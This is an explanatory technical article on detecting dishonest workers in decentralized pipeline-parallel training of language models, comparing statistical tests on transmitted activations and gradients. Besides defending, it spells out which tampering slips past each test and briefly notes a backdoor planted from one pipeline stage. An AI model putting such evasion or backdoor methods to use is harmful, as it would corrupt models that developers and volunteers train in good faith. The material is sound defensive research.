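# Statistical anomaly detection on activations and gradients passed between pipeline stages

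## What does a pipeline stage receive, and what can it check alone?

Pipeline-parallel training splits a neural network that is too large for one machine across several. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs its input through them and passes the result to the machine that holds the next few. When the machines are connected over the internet rather than inside one company's data centre, they may belong to strangers, who can send numbers that the layers never produced. Statistical anomaly detection is one of the less compute-intensive ways to address this, because the checker doesn't repeat the sender's computation. It compares the numbers that arrive with those that usually do and flags the sender if the difference is too large.

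Such training runs already exist. Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which describes the company's collaborative training platform, lists three: Node0-7.5B in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. Pluralis-8B processed 531.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Participants contribute both consumer graphics cards at home and rented cloud machines.

### One batch through four stages

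Suppose a language model is split into four stages. Each stage is a consecutive group of layers, computed by a machine called a worker. In the forward pass, stage 1 receives a batch of text, turns the tokens into vectors and runs them through its layers. Its output is a block of numbers, the activation h₁, which it sends to stage 2. Stage 2 computes h₂ from h₁ and sends it to stage 3, which computes h₃ and sends it to stage 4. Stage 4 runs h₃ through the last layers, predicts each next token and compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was.

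The backward pass works out how each weight should change. Stage 4 computes the derivative of the loss with respect to its own weights, the parameter gradient, and keeps it. It also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to h₃, the activation gradient g₃, and sends that to stage 3. Stage 3 needs g₃ for its own parameter gradient and for the message it owes to stage 2, which follows from the chain rule:

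g₂ = J₃ᵀ g₃

Here J₃ is the matrix of derivatives of h₃ with respect to h₂. Stage 2 does the same and sends g₁ to stage 1. In total, three activations go forward across the three stage boundaries and three activation gradients come back, each with the same shape as its activation. Weights never cross these boundaries.

Pipeline stages exchange large messages. In *SENTINEL*, a Pluralis Research paper on this kind of checking, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) mostly train a Llama-3 model with 600 million parameters. The model represents each token by 1,024 numbers and reads 1,024 tokens at a time, so for four sequences, about 4.2 million numbers cross each stage boundary in each direction, before any compression.

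A false activation affects more stages than a false gradient. If stage 2 sends a false h₂, stages 3 and 4 compute on it, so the loss and the gradients at every stage are wrong. If stage 3 sends a false g₂, it affects only the weight updates in stages 1 and 2.

### Replicas and routing

A single chain of workers would be slow, so several workers, called replicas, usually hold the same stage with the same weights and process different batches. After a certain number of batches, the replicas of a stage average their parameter gradients and all make the same update, which keeps their weights identical. Dolatabadi and colleagues use a standard set-up of 16 stages with 8 replicas each, or 128 workers.

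In a fixed grid of workers, the fifth replica of stage 2 always sends its output to the fifth replica of stage 3. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grid with routes that change from batch to batch, because cheap machines on the internet differ in speed and drop out without warning. Trainer nodes, which are processes that use no GPU and hold no model weights, do the routing. A trainer takes a small batch, checks a shared directory for workers currently serving the first stage, picks one, collects its output and sends it to a worker at the next stage. For the backward pass, the trainer visits the stages in reverse. Because it keeps the intermediate activations, it can give the backward step to a different worker from the one that did the forward step.

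SWARM tolerates machines that fail. If a worker does not respond, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and tries another replica. SWARM has no defence against a worker that returns incorrect output promptly, and may even send such a worker more batches. Trainers send the next batch to the worker with the smallest total processing time so far, and a worker that skips its computation will look very fast.

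### The lone receiver and the verifier

Suppose a worker in stage 3 receives an activation from stage 2. The worker's owner can inspect the tensor, run it through the weights of stage 3, and compare it with any record the worker has kept of past traffic. But the owner can't compute h₂, the correct output of stage 2, without both the weights of stage 2 and h₁, the input stage 2 should have used. The owner lacks the weights, which change at every update, and normally lacks h₁ too. The owner is in a slightly better position on the backward pass, because the worker itself produced h₃, from which stage 4 then computed its gradient, but the owner still lacks the weights of stage 4.

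Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a lack of comparable values. They say that even an honest stage that receives a tensor of all zeros cannot determine whether someone tampered with it. That seems too pessimistic if the stage keeps statistics on earlier tensors. If ten thousand earlier tensors all had roughly the same norm, a tensor with norm zero is wrong whatever the text was. The argument does hold for a false tensor whose overall statistics look ordinary, and Lu and colleagues expect real tampering to be much less obvious than zeros. A stage working alone can therefore detect that a tensor is unusual, but it cannot verify that a tensor is correct.

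Most published detection results come from an easier setting than a stage checking its input alone. Dolatabadi and colleagues place trusted verifier nodes between the stages and route all traffic through them. They assume that fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious, and that honest workers run the first and last stages, which handle the training data and the loss. In the fixed grid, the verifier after stage 2 sees the outputs of all eight replicas at every step. If one replica's outputs drift while the other seven stay put, the verifier has reason to suspect that replica, but if all eight shift together, the more likely cause is training itself, which changes the weights and therefore the activations. A receiver with a single fixed sender cannot distinguish these cases, and its accusation would not be proof, since a dishonest receiver could accuse an honest sender.

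The verifier also lacks the sender's weights, so it cannot compute the correct output. It does have more data to compare than a single stage has, and the other stages trust it.

SWARM's trainers are an obvious choice for this role because they already handle every signal. In the original design the participants run the trainers, whereas Dolatabadi and colleagues have the network's coordinator run them. Each trainer then has access only to the batches it carries, from one worker per stage at a time, so it has more data than a lone receiver but less than a verifier over a full grid. Future systems may not have centralized trainers, however. Pluralis describes its September 2026 run as a test of peer-to-peer routing in their place. With such routing, the coordinator must either put a trusted node back into the path or leave the checking to the receivers.

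### Why robust averaging does not carry over

Researchers have long studied dishonest participants in data-parallel training, where every participant holds the whole model and sends only parameter gradients. The usual remedy is to replace the average with a statistic that outliers can't shift much, such as the median. Suppose five participants report the gradient of one weight as 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50. The average is −9.16 and the median is 1.0. The median works because all five estimate the same quantity, the slope of the loss at the current weights, each from its own sample of the data. The coordinator needs only that quantity, so it doesn't matter which participant supplies it.

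Activations have no such common target. Five replicas of stage 2 hold representations of five different texts, and stage 3 must continue with each text's own representation, so it can't use a median of the five instead. Lu and colleagues add that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, which makes the average a poor substitute even as an approximation. An average can still serve as a reference for what is normal, as the moving average does in SENTINEL, but this is a much weaker use than replacing the signal with the average.

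Robust averaging still applies inside each stage, where replicas combine their parameter gradients, but it happens only after workers have used the activations they received. If an honest worker at stage 3 receives a false h₂, it correctly computes the parameter gradient for that false input, and its gradient is then the outlier at the averaging step.

### What attackers want

It helps to sort attackers by aim, because the aim determines how visible the attack has to be.

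*Disruption* means stopping the model from learning. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models across six machines and had one intermediate stage either flip the sign of its activations or replace its gradients with random noise. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a dataset of web text, flipped activations raised perplexity from 53 to 989 at an attack rate (the probability of tampering) of 0.3, and to 3,226 at a rate of 0.7. But a smaller model trained on Wikipedia text did slightly better at the lower rate than without an attack (24.8 against 29.8), which Lu and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the clean run. Anyone monitoring the loss will usually notice disruption on this scale, but they can't tell from the loss which stage caused it.

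*Free-riding* is motivated by money or credit. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which participants earn rewards according to the number of backward passes they complete. A participant who could send zeros or last week's tensor undetected would collect the reward and save the electricity. This may harm the model even though the free-rider doesn't intend to.

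In *slow steering*, an attacker over many steps makes small changes that each look like ordinary variation but all push in the same direction. The attacker hopes that the changes will pass the checks and that their effects will accumulate in the weights.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted one from a single intermediate stage. They say this was the first such attack on a pipeline.

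Other participants only read the traffic to reconstruct private training text. They send nothing false, so no test of the signals can detect them.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a run has 40 workers, 10 of them malicious, and a check flags 12 workers. Nine of the 12 are malicious, and the other three are honest, so they are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged workers that are malicious, 9/12 or 75%. Recall is the share of malicious workers that the check flags, 9/10 or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%.

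Precision depends heavily on the proportion of workers that are malicious. The check in this example flags 10% of honest workers. Among 1,000 workers of whom 10 are malicious, it would flag 9 attackers and 99 honest workers, for a precision of about 8%. In the SENTINEL paper's main experiments, 25% to 37.5% of the workers at the attacked stages are malicious, so the precision figures may not carry over to a run with few attackers. False-positive rates also depend on whether they are measured per worker or per signal. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest signals, an honest worker that sends one signal per step would get about 50 false flags in 5,000 steps, and a system that bans workers at the first flag would soon ban nearly every honest worker.

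### The price of certainty

Repeating each stage's computation can catch every false signal, at least from a lone attacker. In the scheme of Lu and colleagues, each stage also holds an up-to-date copy of the previous stage's layers. Stage 2 sends stage 3 both its output h₂ and the input h₁ that produced it. Stage 3 runs its copy on h₁ and checks that the result matches h₂. Stage 2 could cheat by inventing an input and processing it correctly, so stage 1 also sends h₁ directly to stage 3.

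The paper gives a detection rate of 100%, assuming the attacker controls only one stage. Two adjacent stages that cooperate can evade detection. If stage 2 sends a false h₂ and stage 3 doesn't report it, stage 4 will recompute stage 3's work from the false h₂ and find no error. An alarm from stage 3 is also ambiguous, since it may mean that stage 2 sent a false output or that stage 3 made a false report. Lu and colleagues route all transmissions through a trusted central server, but can still only narrow the suspects to two adjacent stages, which their system skips for that pass.

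Duplication also reduces throughput. Dolatabadi and colleagues compare 6,483 tokens per second with duplication against 12,966 with their statistical checks. The first number is exactly half the second, and the paper presents the comparison as conceptual, so the slowdown appears to be calculated rather than measured. Of 320 workers, 160 would train and 160 would repeat their work. Duplication gets an F1 of 100%, while the statistical checks reach 89.5% on a mixture of attacks, with a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 87.2%. Volunteer projects are already short of computing power, and half of it is a lot to give up for about ten more points of F1.

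Statistical checks take little computation because they only read the message. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer node that doubles as a verifier on an ordinary processor costs $0.154 an hour, compared with $1.212 for a GPU worker. Checking should take even less computation relative to recomputation as models grow. Ryabinin and colleagues point out that in a simplified pipeline of n × n matrices, computation grows as n³ but message size grows only as n². The work of a test that reads each number a fixed number of times therefore grows more slowly than the work of recomputing the message.

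Spot checks are a compromise between the two. In the IOTA design, a validator picks a participant at random, reruns part of its training and measures how closely the results agree. Participants do not know when a validator is watching, which should deter a free-rider who expects to stay for months. An attacker who wants to disrupt training may need less time. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because, they argue, some attacks damage training within a few iterations, before a validator is likely to have checked the right worker.

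## How much do honest activations and gradients vary?

A statistical check has to let through everything that honest workers send. The more their activations and gradients vary, the wider the check's limits must be, and the more an attacker can change without being caught. In transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, most of the numbers in an activation are small and can change sign from one text to the next. A handful are thousands of times larger and hardly change.

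### Growth with depth

The activation that a stage sends is a running total. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. A block reads a token's current vector, computes an update and adds it:

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + F(Norm(hₙ))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard length before the block reads it, but the running total itself is not rescaled. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of how the total grows. If the updates are independent and each has norm 1 (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the squared norms add up, so the norm after n updates is about √n. In a 16-layer model with two updates per layer and one layer per stage, the first stage would send vectors of norm about √2, or 1.4, and the last would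 produce vectors of norm about √32, or 5.7.

Norms in real models can grow much faster, because updates often point partly in the direction of the existing total and later blocks can learn to produce larger updates. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found norms in standard models up to 120 times those in a design meant to remove the growth. Model designers disagree about whether to remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the total by the square root of the number of updates, which keeps its typical size roughly constant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats the growth as a signal of layer depth that the network can use, and amplifies it. A verifier therefore can't assume a particular growth profile, and a norm that is ordinary at stage 12 may be far too large at stage 2. SENTINEL, the statistical method of Dolatabadi and colleagues, keeps a separate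 reference for each stage.

### Massive activations

Researchers already knew that a few coordinates in language models carry outliers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) systematically studied the most extreme values and named them massive activations. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the roughly 40,000 numbers output by a middle layer. The median magnitude was 0.2, and 99% of the magnitudes were below about 1.1, but the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In LLaMA2-70B, some exceeded 15,000. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

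These values are predictable. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and last until layer 30. The model also depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite. But when they replaced the values with their averages over 100 texts, perplexity on a Wikipedia test set stayed at 5.47.

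Massive activations make the norm of a whole tensor a very poor check. Given the magnitudes above, the four largest values account for more than 95% of the squared norm. A dishonest sender could keep those four and set the other roughly 40,000 to zero, erasing nearly all the information about the sentence while lowering the norm by less than 2%. The norm varies more than that between honest texts, since the largest value alone has a standard deviation of 5.5% of its mean. The four values account for a smaller share of the squared norm in longer texts, because the number of ordinary values grows with length but the number of massive ones doesn't.

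The size of the outliers depends heavily on how the model is built and trained. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing a few settings at a time. Some of their results are below. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and a gate is a learned multiplier that can turn down an attention head's output.

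| Change to the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice the training data | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Gate on each attention head | 186 | 10.1 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 10.1 |

The last two models predict text equally well, but their largest activations differ by a factor of more than 200. An operator therefore has to learn a bound during the run instead of copying one from a similar model.

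### Which sources of variation are large?

*Token position* makes the largest difference. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the norm of the first token jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. In one of them, Pythia 410M, the jump came at layer 5 whatever the input. Which token comes first hardly matters either. In the models that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* examines, over 98% of vocabulary items produce massive activations in the first position.

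Massive activations at full stops and line breaks are harder to allow for, because their positions change with the text. In Mixtral-8x7B, they can also occur at words such as "and" and "of". A SWARM trainer has the text of its batch, so it could in principle set limits by token as well as by position, but a middle pipeline stage normally can't.

*The text* causes most of the variation in ordinary coordinates. Over 100 texts, Sun and colleagues' median-sized coordinate in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An honest value of −0.3 or 0.7 would be unremarkable, so the average poorly predicts the value for a particular text. The largest coordinate averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. A reference built from past traffic therefore works best for predicting the coordinates that carry the least information about the text.

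*Drift* happens because training changes the weights. It is mostly slow, except at the start of training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that massive activations are absent from a newly initialized model and often peak early, then decline. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them emerge in two Pythia models at around step 1,000. A reference fixed before then would be wrong by orders of magnitude for the first token.

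Later changes are much smaller. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a model from near the peak of its activation scale. The median magnitude fell by 11% with a constant learning rate and by 18% with a falling one. SENTINEL's exponential moving average for activations gives the newest step's average a weight of 10%, so it can easily follow a decline spread over thousands of steps.

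The coordinates that carry the massive values are harder to predict. McClendon and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds and got different coordinates. In their 51-million-parameter model, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 to 207 before settling by about step 5,000. The gap between the leading coordinates and the rest may take longer to settle, since in Pythia-410m it was still widening at step 143,000. Most of the SENTINEL experiments train a model of similar size for only 5,000 steps, so they probably involve milder outliers than a long training run of a large model would.

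*Loss spikes*, sudden jumps in the loss during otherwise healthy training, may cause large but brief variation. There seem to be no measurements of how much they change honest activations. A bad weight update should affect all replicas of a stage together, but one unusual batch would make only a single replica look abnormal, which is much harder to distinguish from an attack.

*Low-precision arithmetic* normally adds little variation. Rounding to bfloat16, a common training format, changes a number by at most about 0.4%, though for a value of 2,622 this can mean an error of 8, which is 40 times the median activation. Overflow, where a value exceeds the largest number a format can hold, is more serious. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma-3 overflowed in another format, float16, which produced infinities and invalid gradients.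 An honest worker using the wrong number format could therefore be mistaken for a saboteur.

Different GPUs add up the same products in different orders and so round differently. This can cause a mismatch if a validator recomputes an output and expects an exact match, but the differences should be tiny compared with those caused by different texts. The SENTINEL experiment on rented cloud machines used two kinds of GPU but could not test this, because Dolatabadi and colleagues put one kind at the ends of the pipeline and the other at all the stages between, so replicas of the same stage always ran on the same kind.

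*Compression* changes the signal. In the same experiment, workers subtracted fixed position and token vectors from each activation and projected the rest into a space about 25 times smaller, which leaves about 40 numbers per token for a model that starts with 1,024. The projection mixes coordinates, so the verifier can't reuse limits learned on uncompressed signals. Workers also sent one extra number per token for the fixed token vectors. Dolatabadi and colleagues left this number out of the check because it can vary a lot between batches.

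### Why activation gradients are so small

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients. Much of the gap arises because training code usually divides the loss by the number of tokens in the batch, which is 4,096 for four sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a token's gradient has norm 1 before this division and is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, each entry has magnitude 1/32 before the division and about 0.000008 after it.

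Normalization reduces it further. Let x be a token's vector before normalization, rms(x) the root mean square of its entries, and g the gradient that arrives at the normalized output. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive the bound

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖γ‖∞ ‖g‖ / rms(x)

where ‖γ‖∞ is the largest of the learned scale factors that follow the normalization. If x is ten times as large, the bound on the gradient that passes back through the normalization is ten times smaller. A standard transformer normalizes the final activation before it predicts the next token, so the gradient is subject to this bound before it reaches the first stage boundary on its way back.

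Gradients also have outliers inside the layers. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so their gradients accumulate there on the backward pass. Chen and colleagues found that at the normalized input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. Little of this reaches the stage boundary, because the first token's massive activation makes rms(x) large, which shrinks the gradient as it passes back through the normalization. Gradients also flow back directly along the running total, skipping the block, and the norm of the gradient along this path hardly changed across most attention blocks. Activation gradients at neighbouring boundaries should therefore differ less in size than the activations do.

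The scale still shifts during training. If a token's root mean square fell by 18%, the bound above would rise by 22%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked one component of the first token's gradient and found that its concentration grows during training in the middle and late layers, and that gates on attention keep that concentration much lower. A limit on gradients must therefore be far smaller than one on activations, and the verifier has to update it separately.

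### One bound or many?

A verifier that accepts any activation in which no number exceeds 3,000 would accept LLaMA2-7B's largest honest value, 2,622, but would also let an attacker multiply a typical value of 0.2 by 15,000. A limit of three standard deviations for that value's coordinate would keep it between −0.7 and 1.1.

The same problem occurs in quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. When Chen and colleagues stored activations as 8-bit integers with a separate range for each token, their standard model performed almost as well as before. Its accuracy at finding a fact in a text of 2,048 tokens fell to nearly zero when they used a single fixed range for the whole tensor, because a range wide enough for the outliers made the steps between stored values too coarse for everything else.

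Tighter limits need more data. A norm limit for each stage is one number, which the verifier can estimate from a few hundred signals. Separate limits for 1,024 coordinates at 1,024 positions require about a million numbers, and the verifier has to keep updating them as coordinates change roles. Giving each coordinate the same limits at every position is a reasonable compromise, but the two massive coordinates in LLaMA2-7B would need limits wide enough for the first token, leaving them almost unprotected at every other position. Even the tightest limits must allow for differences between texts, which collecting more signals does not reduce.

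### How far independent references agree

A verifier that receives only part of the traffic also has a noisier reference. A moving average with SENTINEL's activation setting is about as precise as a plain average of 19 independent steps. Over 19 steps, a verifier covering eight replicas receives about 150 signals, while a trainer that carries one batch per step receives 19. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3, the reference would be off by about 0.02 with 150 signals and 0.07 with 19.

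Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how much references differed between nodes in their cloud run, where 32 trainer nodes each kept their own references and synchronized them only once, at the end of the warm-up. They computed the standard deviation across the 32 references and averaged it over all layers. This average shrank during training for activations and grew for activation gradients, but the gradient value stayed near 10⁻⁷, which they take as a sign that the references evolve similarly.

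Trainers may disagree more about gradients than the figure suggests, because the gradients themselves are tiny. A spread of 10⁻⁷ would be 1% of a typical gradient entry of 10⁻⁵ but 100% of an entry of 10⁻⁷. The average over layers could also hide one stage where trainers disagree badly. The researchers provide better evidence by tracking the deviation scores of one layer-12 worker across all 32 trainers. The scores and the limits followed similar paths, so the trainers would usually have judged the worker alike. But all 32 trainers drew their text from the same filtered web dataset, and trainers that handled different languages or subjects would probably agree less.

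## Which statistical tests can be run on arriving activations?

The simplest tests a verifier node can run on an arriving activation measure only how large its entries are. Others compare the activation with the reference (the stored average of past accepted signals), either entry by entry or as a distribution. The most thorough tests also account for which entries usually rise and fall together.

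A four-number example shows how the tests differ. Suppose the reference is (4, −2, 1, −1) and an honest worker sends (5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5). A dishonest worker could double the honest values or reverse their signs. In the main SENTINEL experiments, each activation holds about 12.6 million numbers because a worker processes 12 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time.

### Norm and range bounds

A norm bound accepts an activation h with m entries if

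‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + hₘ²) ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold. A range bound requires every entry to lie between two limits. Both take a single pass through the activation and need only one or two stored numbers per stage.

The honest signal above has a norm of 5.63. Doubling the signal raises the norm to 11.27, but the norm stays at 5.63 if the worker negates the signal, shuffles its entries, or replaces it with random numbers rescaled to that norm. An all-zero signal passes too, unless the verifier also sets a minimum norm.

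Engineers use range bounds against faulty hardware. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on memory errors, explains that the damaging errors come mostly from flipped bits that make a number very large. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, a 2020 paper, notes that a tighter range gives more protection but can make the network less accurate. Range bounds work better against hardware faults than against attacks, because an attacker can choose false values inside the range.

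Activations need a separate check for NaN ("not a number") values, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false in standard floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that flags scores above a threshold will therefore accept an activation full of NaNs, which would corrupt the reference.

A norm bound is simple enough to check on data that the checker can't read. In *NOMAI* (2026), a design for training on many users' private data, a committee checks the norm of each user's gradient while the gradient is split into secret shares. Any gradient that passes this check counts as valid, however the user produced it.

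### Mean absolute difference

The simplest comparison with the reference r averages the gaps between matching entries:

D = (|h₁ − r₁| + … + |hₘ − rₘ|) / m

This is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625 for the honest signal. Doubling the signal raises the result to 2.75, and negating the signal raises it to 4.375, so a threshold of 1 would catch both. The test needs one subtraction per entry and a reference as large as the activation, about 50 megabytes per stage at 32-bit precision.

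Averaging over millions of entries can hide a change to a few important ones. The four massive activations that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B add up to 5,448. Setting them to zero in a text of 1,024 tokens would change the mean absolute difference by only about 0.0013, even though the model can't predict text without them.

Zeros can even score better than honest activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical coordinate has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across texts. If its values are roughly normally distributed, an honest value is on average about 0.24 from the mean, while zero is only 0.2 away. SENTINEL helps against this by flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

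A worker could also move each entry to the opposite side of the reference. The honest signal then becomes (3, −2.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the mean absolute difference is still 0.625. This is serious because the difference from the average carries the information about the particular text, and the worker has reversed all of it.

### Squared distance after z-scoring

Z-scoring a tensor means subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. SENTINEL's second test z-scores the signal and the reference separately, then averages the squared differences between matching entries. The result depends only on the correlation ρ between the two tensors:

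D = 2(1 − ρ)

The distance is 0 if the two patterns match perfectly, about 2 if they are unrelated and 4 if they are exact opposites. In the example, ρ is 0.988, so the honest signal scores 0.024 and the negated signal 3.976. Random noise scores about 2 even if it has the same norm as honest output. Computing the distance takes a few passes through the activation.

Doubling the signal, or adding the same constant to every entry, doesn't change this distance. Doubling still does harm, because the next block normalizes its input, so its update stays the same size while the running total it is added to has doubled. The update then counts for half as much relative to the total.

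Outliers are also a problem here because they dominate the correlation. An activation that keeps only the four massive values from the short LLaMA2-7B sentence has a correlation of at least 0.97 with the honest activation, so the two are only about 0.05 apart after z-scoring.

A constant tensor has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be z-scored. If the software substitutes zeros, the distance is always 1, the same as for an honest signal with a correlation of 0.5.

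### Sign flip ratio

The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose sign differs from the reference. It is 0 for both the honest signal and the doubled one, and 1 for the negated one. The verifier needs to store only the signs, which take about 1.6 megabytes for 12.6 million entries. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so it is easier to compare across stages than a mean absolute difference.

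For the same reason, a worker can multiply every entry by a different positive number without changing the ratio. Small numbers of flips are also hard to detect, because signs vary even when workers are honest. An entry with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 is negative about 25% of the time. If all entries were like this, an attacker who flipped 1% of signs at random would raise the ratio only from 25% to 25.5%.

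### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution must move to turn it into another. For two equally long lists of numbers, it can be computed by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between numbers of the same rank. Sorting n numbers takes time proportional to n log n (*Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, 2025).

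Token vectors have no natural order, so the verifier first turns each one into a single number. It picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and takes the dot product of each token's vector with u, which is called a random projection. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the average, over many random directions, of the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the projected signal and the projected reference.

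Suppose the four numbers in the example are two tokens with two coordinates each. The reference tokens are (4, −2) and (1, −1). Projected onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), they become 0.8 and −0.2, while the honest tokens become 1.8 and −0.3. After sorting each set, the gaps between matching values are 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.55. A full test would repeat this for other directions.

| Signal sent | Norm | Mean absolute difference | Z-scored distance | Sign flip ratio | Wasserstein, one direction |
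|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.63 | 0.625 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Doubled | 11.27 | 2.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Negated | 5.63 | 4.375 | 3.98 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Two tokens swapped | 5.63 | 1.875 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Mirrored through the reference | 3.97 | 0.625 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.45 |

Swapping vectors between tokens doesn't change the Wasserstein distance, because sorting discards their order. A worker could give every token another token's vector and still pass this test, even though the next stage would receive the vectors in the wrong order.

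More directions give a more stable estimate. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) tested vectors of up to 1,000 coordinates and found that the estimate stabilized by about 100 directions. For a SENTINEL activation, 100 directions would take about 1.3 billion multiplications plus sorting, compared with 12.6 million subtractions for the mean absolute difference.

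Random directions also dilute narrow changes. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions has entries of about 1/32, so a shift of 1 in a single coordinate moves the projection by only about 0.03. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) defines an alternative that uses the direction with the largest difference instead of the average. This should be more sensitive to narrow changes, but the verifier has to search for that direction. Projections of high-dimensional vectors are also approximately Gaussian under mild conditions, as *Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (2022) notes, so most random directions show little beyond a change in mean or spread.

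The test can still catch subtle attacks. In an example from Dolatabadi and colleagues, two workers at layer 13 began flipping the signs of 1% of their activations at random, and the sliced Wasserstein distance exposed both immediately.

### Mahalanobis distance

None of the tests so far uses the fact that some coordinates usually move together. The Mahalanobis distance does:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

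Here x is a token's vector, μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The distance is 1.03 if both are 1 above their averages, and 4.47 if one is 1 above and the other is 1 below. The mean absolute difference from μ is 1 in both cases.

Researchers often use Mahalanobis distance to find inputs unlike a model's training data. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared distances for spotting requests that a dialogue system wasn't built to handle. Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance, which ignores correlations, by a wide margin. But those requests came from ordinary users, not from people trying to evade detection.

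The test takes much more computation than SENTINEL's tests. With 1,024 coordinates per token, Σ has about a million entries, and the verifier must use all of them for every token. One activation takes about 13 billion multiplications, ten times as many as 100 random projections. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12 million weights at this width and uses each about once per token, so the test would take around a twelfth as much computation as the layer's forward pass. Treating the whole activation as one vector is impossible, since Σ would have more than 10¹⁴ entries.

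*TrustMix* (2026) inverts the covariance matrix only once per trained model, but during training a verifier would have to keep updating it as the weights change, which adds computation. The matrix may also be close to non-invertible if some coordinates hardly vary independently. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) handles this by adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry before inverting.

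There are two ways to reduce the computation this test needs. To detect unfamiliar prompts, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages all the token vectors in an input and tests only the average. A verifier could do the same for each sequence, but it would miss any changes that cancel out across tokens, including swaps. Compression is more promising. If each token were compressed to roughly 40 numbers, as in SENTINEL's cloud experiment, Σ would have only about 1,600 entries.

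Even with a perfect covariance matrix, mirroring a vector through the average leaves its Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same distribution. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of numbers below each value in the two sets and finds where the shares differ most. Like the Wasserstein distance, it requires sorting the numbers and doesn't depend on their original order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also doesn't measure how extreme an outlier is, so raising the largest value from 5 to 500 can leave the result unchanged.

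For this test the verifier should keep samples of past activations instead of their average, because averaging removes most of the normal spread. It also can't use the standard significance levels. If the 12.6 million numbers in each set are independent, the test rejects at the 5% level when the shares differ by 0.05 percentage points. Two honest batches of different text could easily differ by more than that, so the verifier would have to learn from honest traffic how large the differences usually are, as it does for the other tests.

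Some two-sample tests compare whole vectors. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, applies a similarity function to every pair, so it can detect changes in how coordinates vary together. Two activations with 12,288 tokens each have about 150 million pairs between them, so the verifier would probably have to test a random subset.

### SENTINEL with one test at a time

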